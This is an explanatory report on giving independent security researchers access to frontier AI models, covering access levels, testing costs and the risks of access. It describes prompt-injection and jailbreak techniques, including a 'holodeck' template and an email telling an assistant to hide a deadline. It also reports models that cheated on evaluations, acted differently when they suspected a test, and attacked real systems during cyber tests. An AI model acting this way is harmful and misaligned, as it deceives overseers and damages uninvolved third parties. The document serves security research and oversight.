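# Access to the best frontier AI models from all developers for independent security research

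## What would a shared security project need, and why from every leading developer?

A shared AI security project is a research effort to find and repair weaknesses in AI models on behalf of several developers and the public, with none of those developers in charge. It needs access to the models it studies. The strongest models belong to competing companies, and each company decides, within any limits governments set, who may use its models and under which restrictions.

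The developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Moonshot in China. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The boundary is loose, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says only "particularly capable general-purpose AI". A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Most leading developers therefore keep them secret and instead offer an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs send requests to the model on the developer's own computers and receive its answers. Other developers publish their weights, and researchers can use these open-weight models as partial substitutes for the closed ones.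 Developers also add safeguards, meaning training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring.

Three kinds of attack come up constantly. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, so that it explains, say, how to build a weapon. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in an email, web page or file that a model reads while working for someone, and it turns the model against that person. A backdoor is a flaw that someone plants during training, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. (There are many others. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life and by what the attacker wants, can do and knows.)

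Defenses had improved by late 2025 but were still unreliable. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt-injection success rates were falling, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. On backdoors, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites an experiment in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples could manipulate a model's output.

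### Research on models and research with models

In research on models, researchers attack a model, work out why it failed and test a repair. They can also do research with models, using a strong one as a tool to find flaws in ordinary software or to write the code and run the experiments for the research project itself.

The second use is clearly in demand. Anthropic at first gave only selected defenders access to its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 200 companies and governments had access, and that organizations had spent two months lobbying for it.

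A model used as a research tool mainly has to be capable, affordable and unlikely to refuse the work. When researchers study the model itself, they also want to train it further or look at its internals, so the level of access matters as well as the choice of model. A developer can allow one use and not the other, so saying that an outside group "has access" to a model doesn't make clear which use is allowed. The two uses overlap in automated attack research, which uses one model to write attacks and another as the target.

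### Why the project needs the best models

Results on one model may not hold for another. The best evidence comes from a public prompt injection contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model also hid what it had done from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

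Afterwards the team replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. 45% of them worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat biased in the newer model's favor, because the set included attacks written against Gemini 2.5 Pro and nobody had been able to tune one against Gemini 3 Pro. But the set included at most nine attacks per scenario from any one model, or 369 in total. Even if 369 attacks had been written against Gemini 2.5 Pro and all had worked, removing them would only lower its rate to about 36%. Anyone who assumed that the older model's rate applied to the newer one would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of two or more.

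The replay also showed that attacks transfer more readily from well-defended models to weakly defended ones than the reverse. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but the asymmetry holds across the whole set of models. A project confined to weakly defended models would collect many attacks but learn little from them about the well-defended ones.

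Strictly, this argument supports studying the most robust models, which are not necessarily the most capable. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to attack (r = −0.31, not statistically significant). More capable models did resist better within the Claude family, but across families the developer's training recipe seemed to matter more than capability.

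All these models date from 2025, and the organizers expected their results to become outdated. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

A recurring contest on released models still misses unreleased ones. AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025 that every major model spends months inside its company before release, and security failures can already happen during that time. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

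### The model access gap

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, warned that closed releases could leave outside researchers without the access that important safety work requires. A more recent worry is about time. Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "model access gap" to mean the difference between what a developer's employees can use and what outside safety researchers and auditors can use. Nardo expects public models to lag the best internal ones by three to six months, but the post does not derive this estimate from data.

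The argument is mostly about research with models. Let Uplift(T) be the factor by which the best internal model at time T speeds up research, and let δ be the lag. Insiders then have an advantage of Uplift(T) / Uplift(T − δ). If progress were exponential, this ratio would stay the same for a fixed lag. Nardo assumes that progress is faster than exponential, in which case the ratio grows even though the lag does not. The post illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress:

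| Forecast date | Speed-up from best internal model | From a model 3 months older | From a model 6 months older |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | 2.8× | about 2× | about 1.5× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

With a three-month lag, the insiders' advantage grows from 1.4-fold to about 20-fold within a year. Nardo concedes that the table probably overstates the problem, because the speed-ups are for software research and outsiders do much work that AI accelerates less. The numbers also depend on the forecast being right, and the whole argument depends on progress accelerating. If it doesn't accelerate, a lag of a few months is a minor problem for outsiders.

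Nardo lists five causes of the gap, from most to least severe:

- developers never release the model;
- they release it late;
- safeguards block outsiders' work but not insiders';
- prices and usage limits keep outsiders from running the model at scale;
- outsiders cannot train the model for their own tasks.

The third cause probably ranks higher for security research, because requests from people who study attacks resemble requests from attackers. Nardo had not seen safety researchers complain about refusals, but commenters on the post did. One called the cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrustworthy models. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5, its public model, and that some legitimate security work might get routed away from it.

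*If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post by Brinton, draws on a chart by the evaluation group METR that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models led the public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. This confirms a gap at one company, but it doesn't confirm the estimated three to six months, because the figure is in index points, not a length of time.

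Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. A public release takes work that doesn't advance a company's own research, such as building filters, preparing cloud deployments, dealing with lawyers and training the model to make slides. A company that believes reaching superintelligence first is worth more than this year's sales has a strong reason to skip that work. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some staff at both companies also have safety reasons for holding models back. The main counterargument is that the companies need the revenue. A commenter on Nardo's post asked how they would keep revenue growing exponentially without selling better models, and nobody in that exchange had more than a speculative answer.

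### Why one developer's models are not enough

Someone who finds a weakness in one company's model cannot tell whether it comes from that company's training or from the technology itself, and the fix depends on which it is. The Gray Swan contest produced evidence of both kinds. One attack template told the model that it was inside a "holodeck" simulation with a control panel. It worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios with minimal changes of wording. Dziemian and colleagues infer a weakness in something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had quite different attack success rates, 8.5% and 4.8%, despite nearly the same score on a test of scientific knowledge, which suggests that vulnerability also depends on the individual developer.

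The evidence for general weaknesses is a little less solid than it looks. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for the next, and the team acknowledges that this may inflate the apparent transfer. Because the contest was about attacks, the claim that defenses need the same cross-company testing is an inference. It is a natural one, because if robustness depends on the training recipe, a defense that works with one recipe may not work with others.

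The organizers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set only to the two government institutes. Even companies that cooperate in a contest do not see each other's weaknesses, so a comparison across companies needs someone they all trust with the data.

Access from every developer would also make the project more independent, because no one company could stop the work by withdrawing. It would not prevent redactions, since each company could still redact its own part. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold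 information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but readers still cannot check METR's reasoning.

How many developers are enough is less clear. The contest covered models from nine, and nobody has worked out how much the ninth added.

### Two proposals that presuppose access

Evan Miyazono, in an essay for the Institute for Progress (a US think tank), proposes a government AI Security Office that would start with a $250 million pilot targeting backdoors, or "sleeper agents". The essay cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert hidden flaws into the code it wrote when a trigger was present, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In the pilot, a red team would attack the leading developers' data selection and later training stages, and a blue team would assess existing defensive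 tools and look for gaps. The Defense and Commerce departments would jointly set up the office, which would have fewer than 200 staff and spend roughly 80% of its money on outside work.

Miyazono argues for a shared body because developers are racing each other and have too few experts for each to build its own tools, while nonprofits are too small. Miyazono thinks TrojAI, a US intelligence program on the same problem, is held back by its small scale and a lack of close coordination with the companies that make the models. Yet the essay mostly assumes that the companies will cooperate, citing their interest in robustness "as long as it doesn't hamper progress" and promising no new regulation. To test whether someone could poison a company's training data, a red team needs access to the training process, which is far more than an API offers. The plan also covers only American developers.

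The second idea is an international research body modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Chatham House, a London policy institute, examined it in about mid-2024 and was more explicit about access. To study frontier models, such a body would need "privileged, structured access" to them, meaning controlled use through an interface while the weights stay with the developer. It would also need access to the training data and other material on each model's design. It could then compare the robustness of different companies' models in a way no single company can. Leading developers had already promised access to select researchers, but Chatham House doubted that voluntary promises would mean much without regulation.

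The institute also acknowledged difficulties. A body that does not build the most capable models depends on what companies choose to tell it and learns of problems late. Large technology firms might capture it. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so a common institution would be hard to found. Effective testing might require the ability to copy a model, which could hurt the developer commercially and spread the model before anyone had tested it adequately. Chatham House thought this last problem would be smaller for research into how models work internally, since that may not need the latest models.

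## How much access does each kind of security research require?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what researchers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. Plenty of one only partly makes up for too little of another. Testers with three days will not get through extensive documentation, and testers who can only send queries will struggle to find a backdoor even if they have all the training data.

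For the model itself, Charnock and colleagues use three terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or the ability to train it further through an interface. White-box access means seeing and changing everything. They then combine all three parts into access levels, each of which includes the one before:

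| Level | Model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions from earlier in training, a version without harmlessness training, raw reasoning text, filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal test results, some detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Training on the researcher's own data, log-probabilities, control over sampling, the filters' responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
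| AL3 | All activations and gradients, training with a custom objective, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, safety training data | More than 20 business days |

At AL1, researchers can find obvious weaknesses, but they test only a tiny share of the possible inputs and mostly have to guess why an attack worked. At AL2, they can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed and test the filters more precisely, but they still can't see most of the model's internal processing. At AL3, they can search inside the model for behavior that no test input has triggered, though they can still miss it because the methods are immature.

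Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities and matched them to three readings of the EU's term "appropriate access", so they fit security research only loosely. The boundaries between levels also differ from paper to paper. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same levels but puts raw reasoning text at AL2, along with a view of selected activations, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. An agreement that promises "AL2 access" should therefore list what that includes.

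### What deeper access adds

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It picks each token after computing a probability for every possible one. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, a researcher who can only sample its responses would need about a thousand tries to see one failure. With log-probabilities, the researcher can see from a single query that the first token of a compliant answer has a probability of 0.1%. This works less well for agents, whose success depends on hundreds of tokens and on what their tools return.

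Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The raw reasoning helps a tester tell a refusal from a lack of ability. It can also suggest whether an agent recognized a hidden instruction as an attack or never noticed it, and the two cases need different fixes.

Researchers can learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have learned that the model behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

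Access to a model's raw reasoning doesn't make up for a weak test, though. METR (2026) had this access for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. But the model cheated a lot, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. More access to the model probably wouldn't have fixed this, but better tasks might have.

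Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to detect signs in activations of things that don't appear in the output. When Anthropic analyzed the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model had classified its situation as a test in 6.5% of cases, while the written reasoning showed such signs in 0.8%. In a later analysis, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text and found such signs 16% of the time where the model had written nothing of the kind. These figures are estimates, because both methods infer meaning from numbers. Apollo Research, which does outside testing and would benefit from more access, cites them to argue that outside testers should get activations too. The argument also applies to security, because an agent that resists attacks mainly when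 it detects a test will look safer than it is.

Gradients show how a small change to an input, or to the weights, would move the model toward a chosen result, such as complying with a harmful request. A program can use them to build attacks automatically. This works very well on image models, but text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) concedes that people writing prompts by hand, and some automated methods that need only queries, can compete with gradient-based attacks on language models. But gradient-based attacks often look like gibberish, so researchers without gradients would probably miss that class of attack.

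Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Researchers can therefore use fine-tuning to find abilities that safeguards only hide, and to learn what an attacker could do with stolen or published weights. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to see whether it could reach the company's "High" capability thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the method within limits that OpenAI set, including that OpenAI had to be able to carry out any recommendation within 14 business days.

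### Are queries enough?

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager analyzed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Company researchers had used internal access to models in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics had done so in one of 18. Seven interviewees, all academics, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Eight complained about missing information. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behavior to training on human feedback, then learned that the developer had not trained it that way.

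Access needs differed by field. Researchers who measured model behavior could do a lot with queries, and one still saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in that work. Those who studied the inner workings of models wanted full access. Robustness research, the area closest to security, relied on fine-tuning and gradients, but only seven of the 66 papers were in that area, so this finding is weak. Several researchers also expected queries to become less adequate as models grew more capable. The later results on test awareness suggest they were right, at least for studies of deception.

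Casper and colleagues argued that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule out others without extra assumptions. They added that queries don't show whether a behavior comes from the model or the filters around it, and reveal little about how to repair a flaw. When they wrote, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had used queries and a little documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and the evidence that such methods find more than queries do came from open-weight models. Anthropic's work with activations has since added evidence from a leading closed model, but Anthropic developed that model itself.

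There is also a good case for black-box access, where researchers can only query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an audit, because queries show how the system would behave in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. The case is stronger for much security work, since most people who attack a closed model can also only query it. For example, the right way to test whether a stranger can make an email assistant leak a file is to send the assistant emails.

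But attackers sometimes have more access than this. They can use gradients to develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and attackers can poison training data before a model has any users. Defenders also want to find and fix every vulnerability, even though an attacker needs only one.

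### The least access for four tasks

Measuring prompt injection on agents requires the least access, somewhat less than AL1. Researchers need automated queries to the exact version that customers use, and a simulated inbox, browser or code repository in which to plant instructions. Participants in the Gray Swan contest successfully attacked all 13 models by writing text. Access to the system prompt and tool settings also helps, because the software around a model can change its performance considerably. With queries alone, researchers often cannot tell whether the model resisted an attack or a filter caught it.

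Testing safeguards takes roughly the model access in AL1, because researchers have to remove the safeguards one at a time. If a request for help with a weapon produces a useless answer, a filter may have blocked the request, the model may have refused, or it may not have known the answer. Researchers can tell which by running the same request with the filters off, and then on a version without refusal training. This also shows what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. More access allows more precise tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores and documented weaknesses, and Charnock and colleagues count this toward AL2.

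Looking for backdoors requires the most access. If a trigger is five words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible triggers, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about three million years. Researchers with white-box access can disturb the activations directly, which may bring out the hidden behavior without the trigger. If they have the training data, they can also search it for poisoned examples. They therefore need at least activations and gradients, and preferably the training data, which means AL3. Casper and colleagues described attacks on activations as an active area of research, so even AL3 allows a serious search but not proof that a model has no backdoors.

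Developers can provide AL3 without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for structured access that lets outsiders run any procedure on the model except copying the weights. They judge that it supports every attack, interpretability and fine-tuning technique they list.

The access needed for the fourth task, building a defense, depends on where the defense sits. Researchers can build a filter, or a rule that an agent must ask before it sends money, with queries alone. To build a defense that changes the model, they have to train it, so they need at least fine-tuning on their own data, which is part of AL2. Many methods need more. Penalizing certain activations during training, for instance, requires a custom objective, which is part of AL3. Someone then has to attack the new version and check that it still does ordinary work well, so the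 project also needs all the access for measuring attacks, both before and after the change. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, nearly three quarters of the papers on alignment (making models act as their users want) involved fine-tuning, and none of the alignment papers used an API.

Researchers can do the technical work on an open-weight model without asking anyone for permission. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having published the weights of frontier models. It listed only less capable open-weight models for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba, and none for Anthropic. Open models are well suited to developing a defense, but researchers would still have to test it on closed models.

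### How much time testers get

Charnock and colleagues take the 20 business days in their access levels from the EU's code of practice for AI developers. They write that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods, build custom software around the model or repeat tests that failed. Testers then rely on the tools they already have, which mostly find obvious weaknesses.

Actual windows have often been far shorter. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them, so individual entries deserve some caution:

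| Model and release | Tester | Window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, before the model's release on February 5. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it had in mind would have taken significant time to develop.

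Many developers don't publish such figures, so the list may not be representative. It is consistent with Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), in which some testers said they now get days where they used to get weeks. Researchers also often have to share one API connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap.

A longer window just before release would still come too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Defense research probably needs months of access too, since 20 business days is a standard for evaluating a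 model and leaves little time to change one and test it again.

### What a precise result costs

Suppose a shared project wants to show that a certain prompt injection succeeds less than once in a thousand tries. It runs the attack n times, and the attack fails every time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The standard 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%. When p is small, that value is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs with no successes. If one run succeeds, the project needs about 4,700 runs in total for the same bound.

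The project's goal is to get this result for 40 scenarios on one model from each of five developers. That makes 200 combinations and 600,000 runs, which would cost $300,000 at $0.50 a run.

The cost depends heavily on what the project wants to claim. Bounding the attack's success rate at 1% takes only 300 runs per combination, or $30,000 in total. If an average across scenarios is enough, the project can spread 3,000 runs per developer over the 40 scenarios for $7,500, but with only 75 runs in each, it has almost a 50% chance of missing a scenario in which the attack works 1% of the time. The 95% confidence applies to each combination separately. To be 95% sure of all 200 bounds at once, the project would need about 8,300 runs per combination, or roughly $830,000. By comparison, the Gray Swan contest averaged only about 510 attempts per model and scenario.

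Even the expensive version covers only one fixed attack. The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that attackers use the same text, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. Casper and colleagues had this sort of extra assumption in mind.

Rate limits can make the plan unworkable even when there is enough money for it. Each developer has to serve 120,000 runs. Over 20 days of testing around the clock, that is about four a minute, and if each run takes ten minutes, around 42 have to be in progress at any time. A three-day window would require 28 a minute and nearly 280 at once. Under a cap of one run a minute, the work would take 83 days. An agent may call the model dozens of times in a single run, so a cap on calls would restrict testing much sooner than the same cap on runs.

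Each developer's share of the bill is $60,000. Research credits worth $1,000 would buy 2,000 runs, too few for even one combination. A PhD student told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that such experiments get "pretty expensive", especially if they need to reach statistical significance. OpenAI was already subsidizing some researchers, but Bucknall and Trager doubted the subsidy was large enough.

These numbers hold only if the model stays the same. If a developer replaces it halfway through, the project has two samples of 1,500 runs, each supporting a bound of only 0.2%. A change to a filter has the same effect, and outsiders may not notice it. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed wanted old versions to stay available after newer ones came out, so that others could repeat a result and compare models fairly. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access to one version makes it harder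 for a developer to report only its best runs. A stable version is nearly essential for defense research, because a before-and-after comparison makes sense only if both measurements start from the same model.

The project would need a fixed version name that covers both the model and its filters, and a promise to keep that version running until another team has had time to check the work. A full repeat would cost another $300,000, so the second team would more likely rerun a random sample of the 200 combinations.

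## Why do developers hesitate, and can the security risks be managed?

Deeper access increases what an outsider could steal, leak or misuse. Hurel and colleagues set out these dangers in May 2026 for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and separate consultations. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project, but the analysis doesn't obviously favor developers, since it argues for wider access with better controls. It covers only closed models and private testers, not government regulators.

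The taskforce distinguished seven risks:

- model theft: someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model;
- model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor;
- safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak or prompt injection, which leaves the model itself unchanged;
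- accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out by mistake;
- credential compromise: an attacker steals a researcher's login;
- access persistence: an account keeps working after the project ends, and someone exploits it.

Few of the real cases that Hurel and colleagues cite involve outside research. Their example of manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose maker started from an open-weight model and so didn't need anyone's permission. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had given researchers the weights, which structured access avoids doing. Restricted access can fail even when the weights aren't shared. Unauthorized users have reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million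 transcripts to find four models*.

### Which access carries which risk

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. A dash marks combinations they considered not applicable. (They also rated "weaponisation", meaning real-world harm done with the model, but treated it as a result of the other risks.)

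| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
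| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and software around the model | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, and that queries and test data carry the least risk overall. Their ratings clearly support the first conclusion. They support the second less clearly, because queries are rated "high" for safety bypass while configuration has no "high" ratings. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings, which are based on expert judgment, published research and known incidents, indicative. The ratings don't measure how likely any of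 these harms is.

The matrix probably overstates the risk of queries for a shared project. Any paying customer can already try to jailbreak or distill a released model, so a researcher with the same access adds almost no risk. The additional risk comes from access that customers don't get, such as access to unreleased models, reduced safeguards and model internals.

The recommended controls are mostly ordinary cybersecurity measures. Hurel and colleagues suggest preventing theft by reviewing session logs, using environments that block exports, and requiring researchers by contract to destroy their data afterward. They suggest limiting reconstruction with interfaces that offer only what the agreed task needs. Hardware security keys make credentials harder to steal, and logins that expire automatically limit persistent access. For safety bypass, they recommend agreed rules on disclosing flaws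 and fine-tuning in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

Their list of controls includes none for model manipulation, although that is one of the main dangers of the access they consider riskiest. The obvious solution is to let researchers change only a separate copy of the model, so that their changes don't reach the version customers use. Sandboxed fine-tuning already provides most of this separation.

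### A leak through an ordinary interface

Even query access can reveal more than a developer intends. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of OpenAI models through the company's API. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, but OpenAI had approved the experiment in advance.

In its final step, a language model turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In large models, h is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. If g(p) is the internal list for a prompt p, the scores are W·g(p), where W is the matrix of weights in the last layer. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns of W. Once someone has collected more than h lists of scores, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent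 lists gives h, the model's width, which is a clue to its total size. The same data also reveal W, up to a change of coordinates that an outsider can't undo.

The attack extracted the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team recovered only the widths and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish them.

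Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. Two years later, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looked one layer deeper, where it is sometimes possible to detect a bottleneck, though that is still very far from copying a model.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper for someone who could both see log-probabilities and adjust the scores of chosen tokens, so the team suggested, among other things, preventing users from combining the two. This would hinder researchers less than removing log-probabilities altogether, because log-probabilities make rare failures much easier to measure.

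The case shows that a developer can't treat an interface as safe just because the weights stay on its own computers. But any customer could have exploited this leak, and a second team found it at about the same time. The developers benefited because outsiders looked for the leak and reported it to them.

### When models under test attacked real systems

Hurel and colleagues mostly left aside harm that a model causes through its own misbehavior. Within three months of their report, several developers and testers had disclosed cases of such harm.

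Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment built by Irregular, an outside security testing company. Claude models had to break into the computers of fictional companies and retrieve hidden information. The prompt said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

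In one test, a fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it in roughly an hour. Anthropic initially found three such cases and could reach two of the affected organizations, neither of which had noticed anything. A later search found a fourth case, from January.

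OpenAI's models had the same problem at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that a model exploited a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target, then found and used login details for the real site. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organization during testing at Irregular.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer,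 who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The containment failures had fairly mundane causes. Nobody at Irregular had checked that the environment was sealed, and the prompts in Anthropic's cases didn't say which systems were off limits. AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Neither Anthropic nor AISI used a monitor that could have stopped these runs. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the behavior began, and staff shut everything down within an hour.

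### What testers have to do now

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the tests have resumed, and that the company has asked every organization testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. By default, the model runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and testers check this before each evaluation. They also let the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Testers tell the model in the prompt what it may and may not do. During the run, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model does something it isn't allowed to do.

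AISI is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring, and internet access now needs a specific justification. OpenAI said it would review how it approves reduced safeguards and internet access for outside tests.

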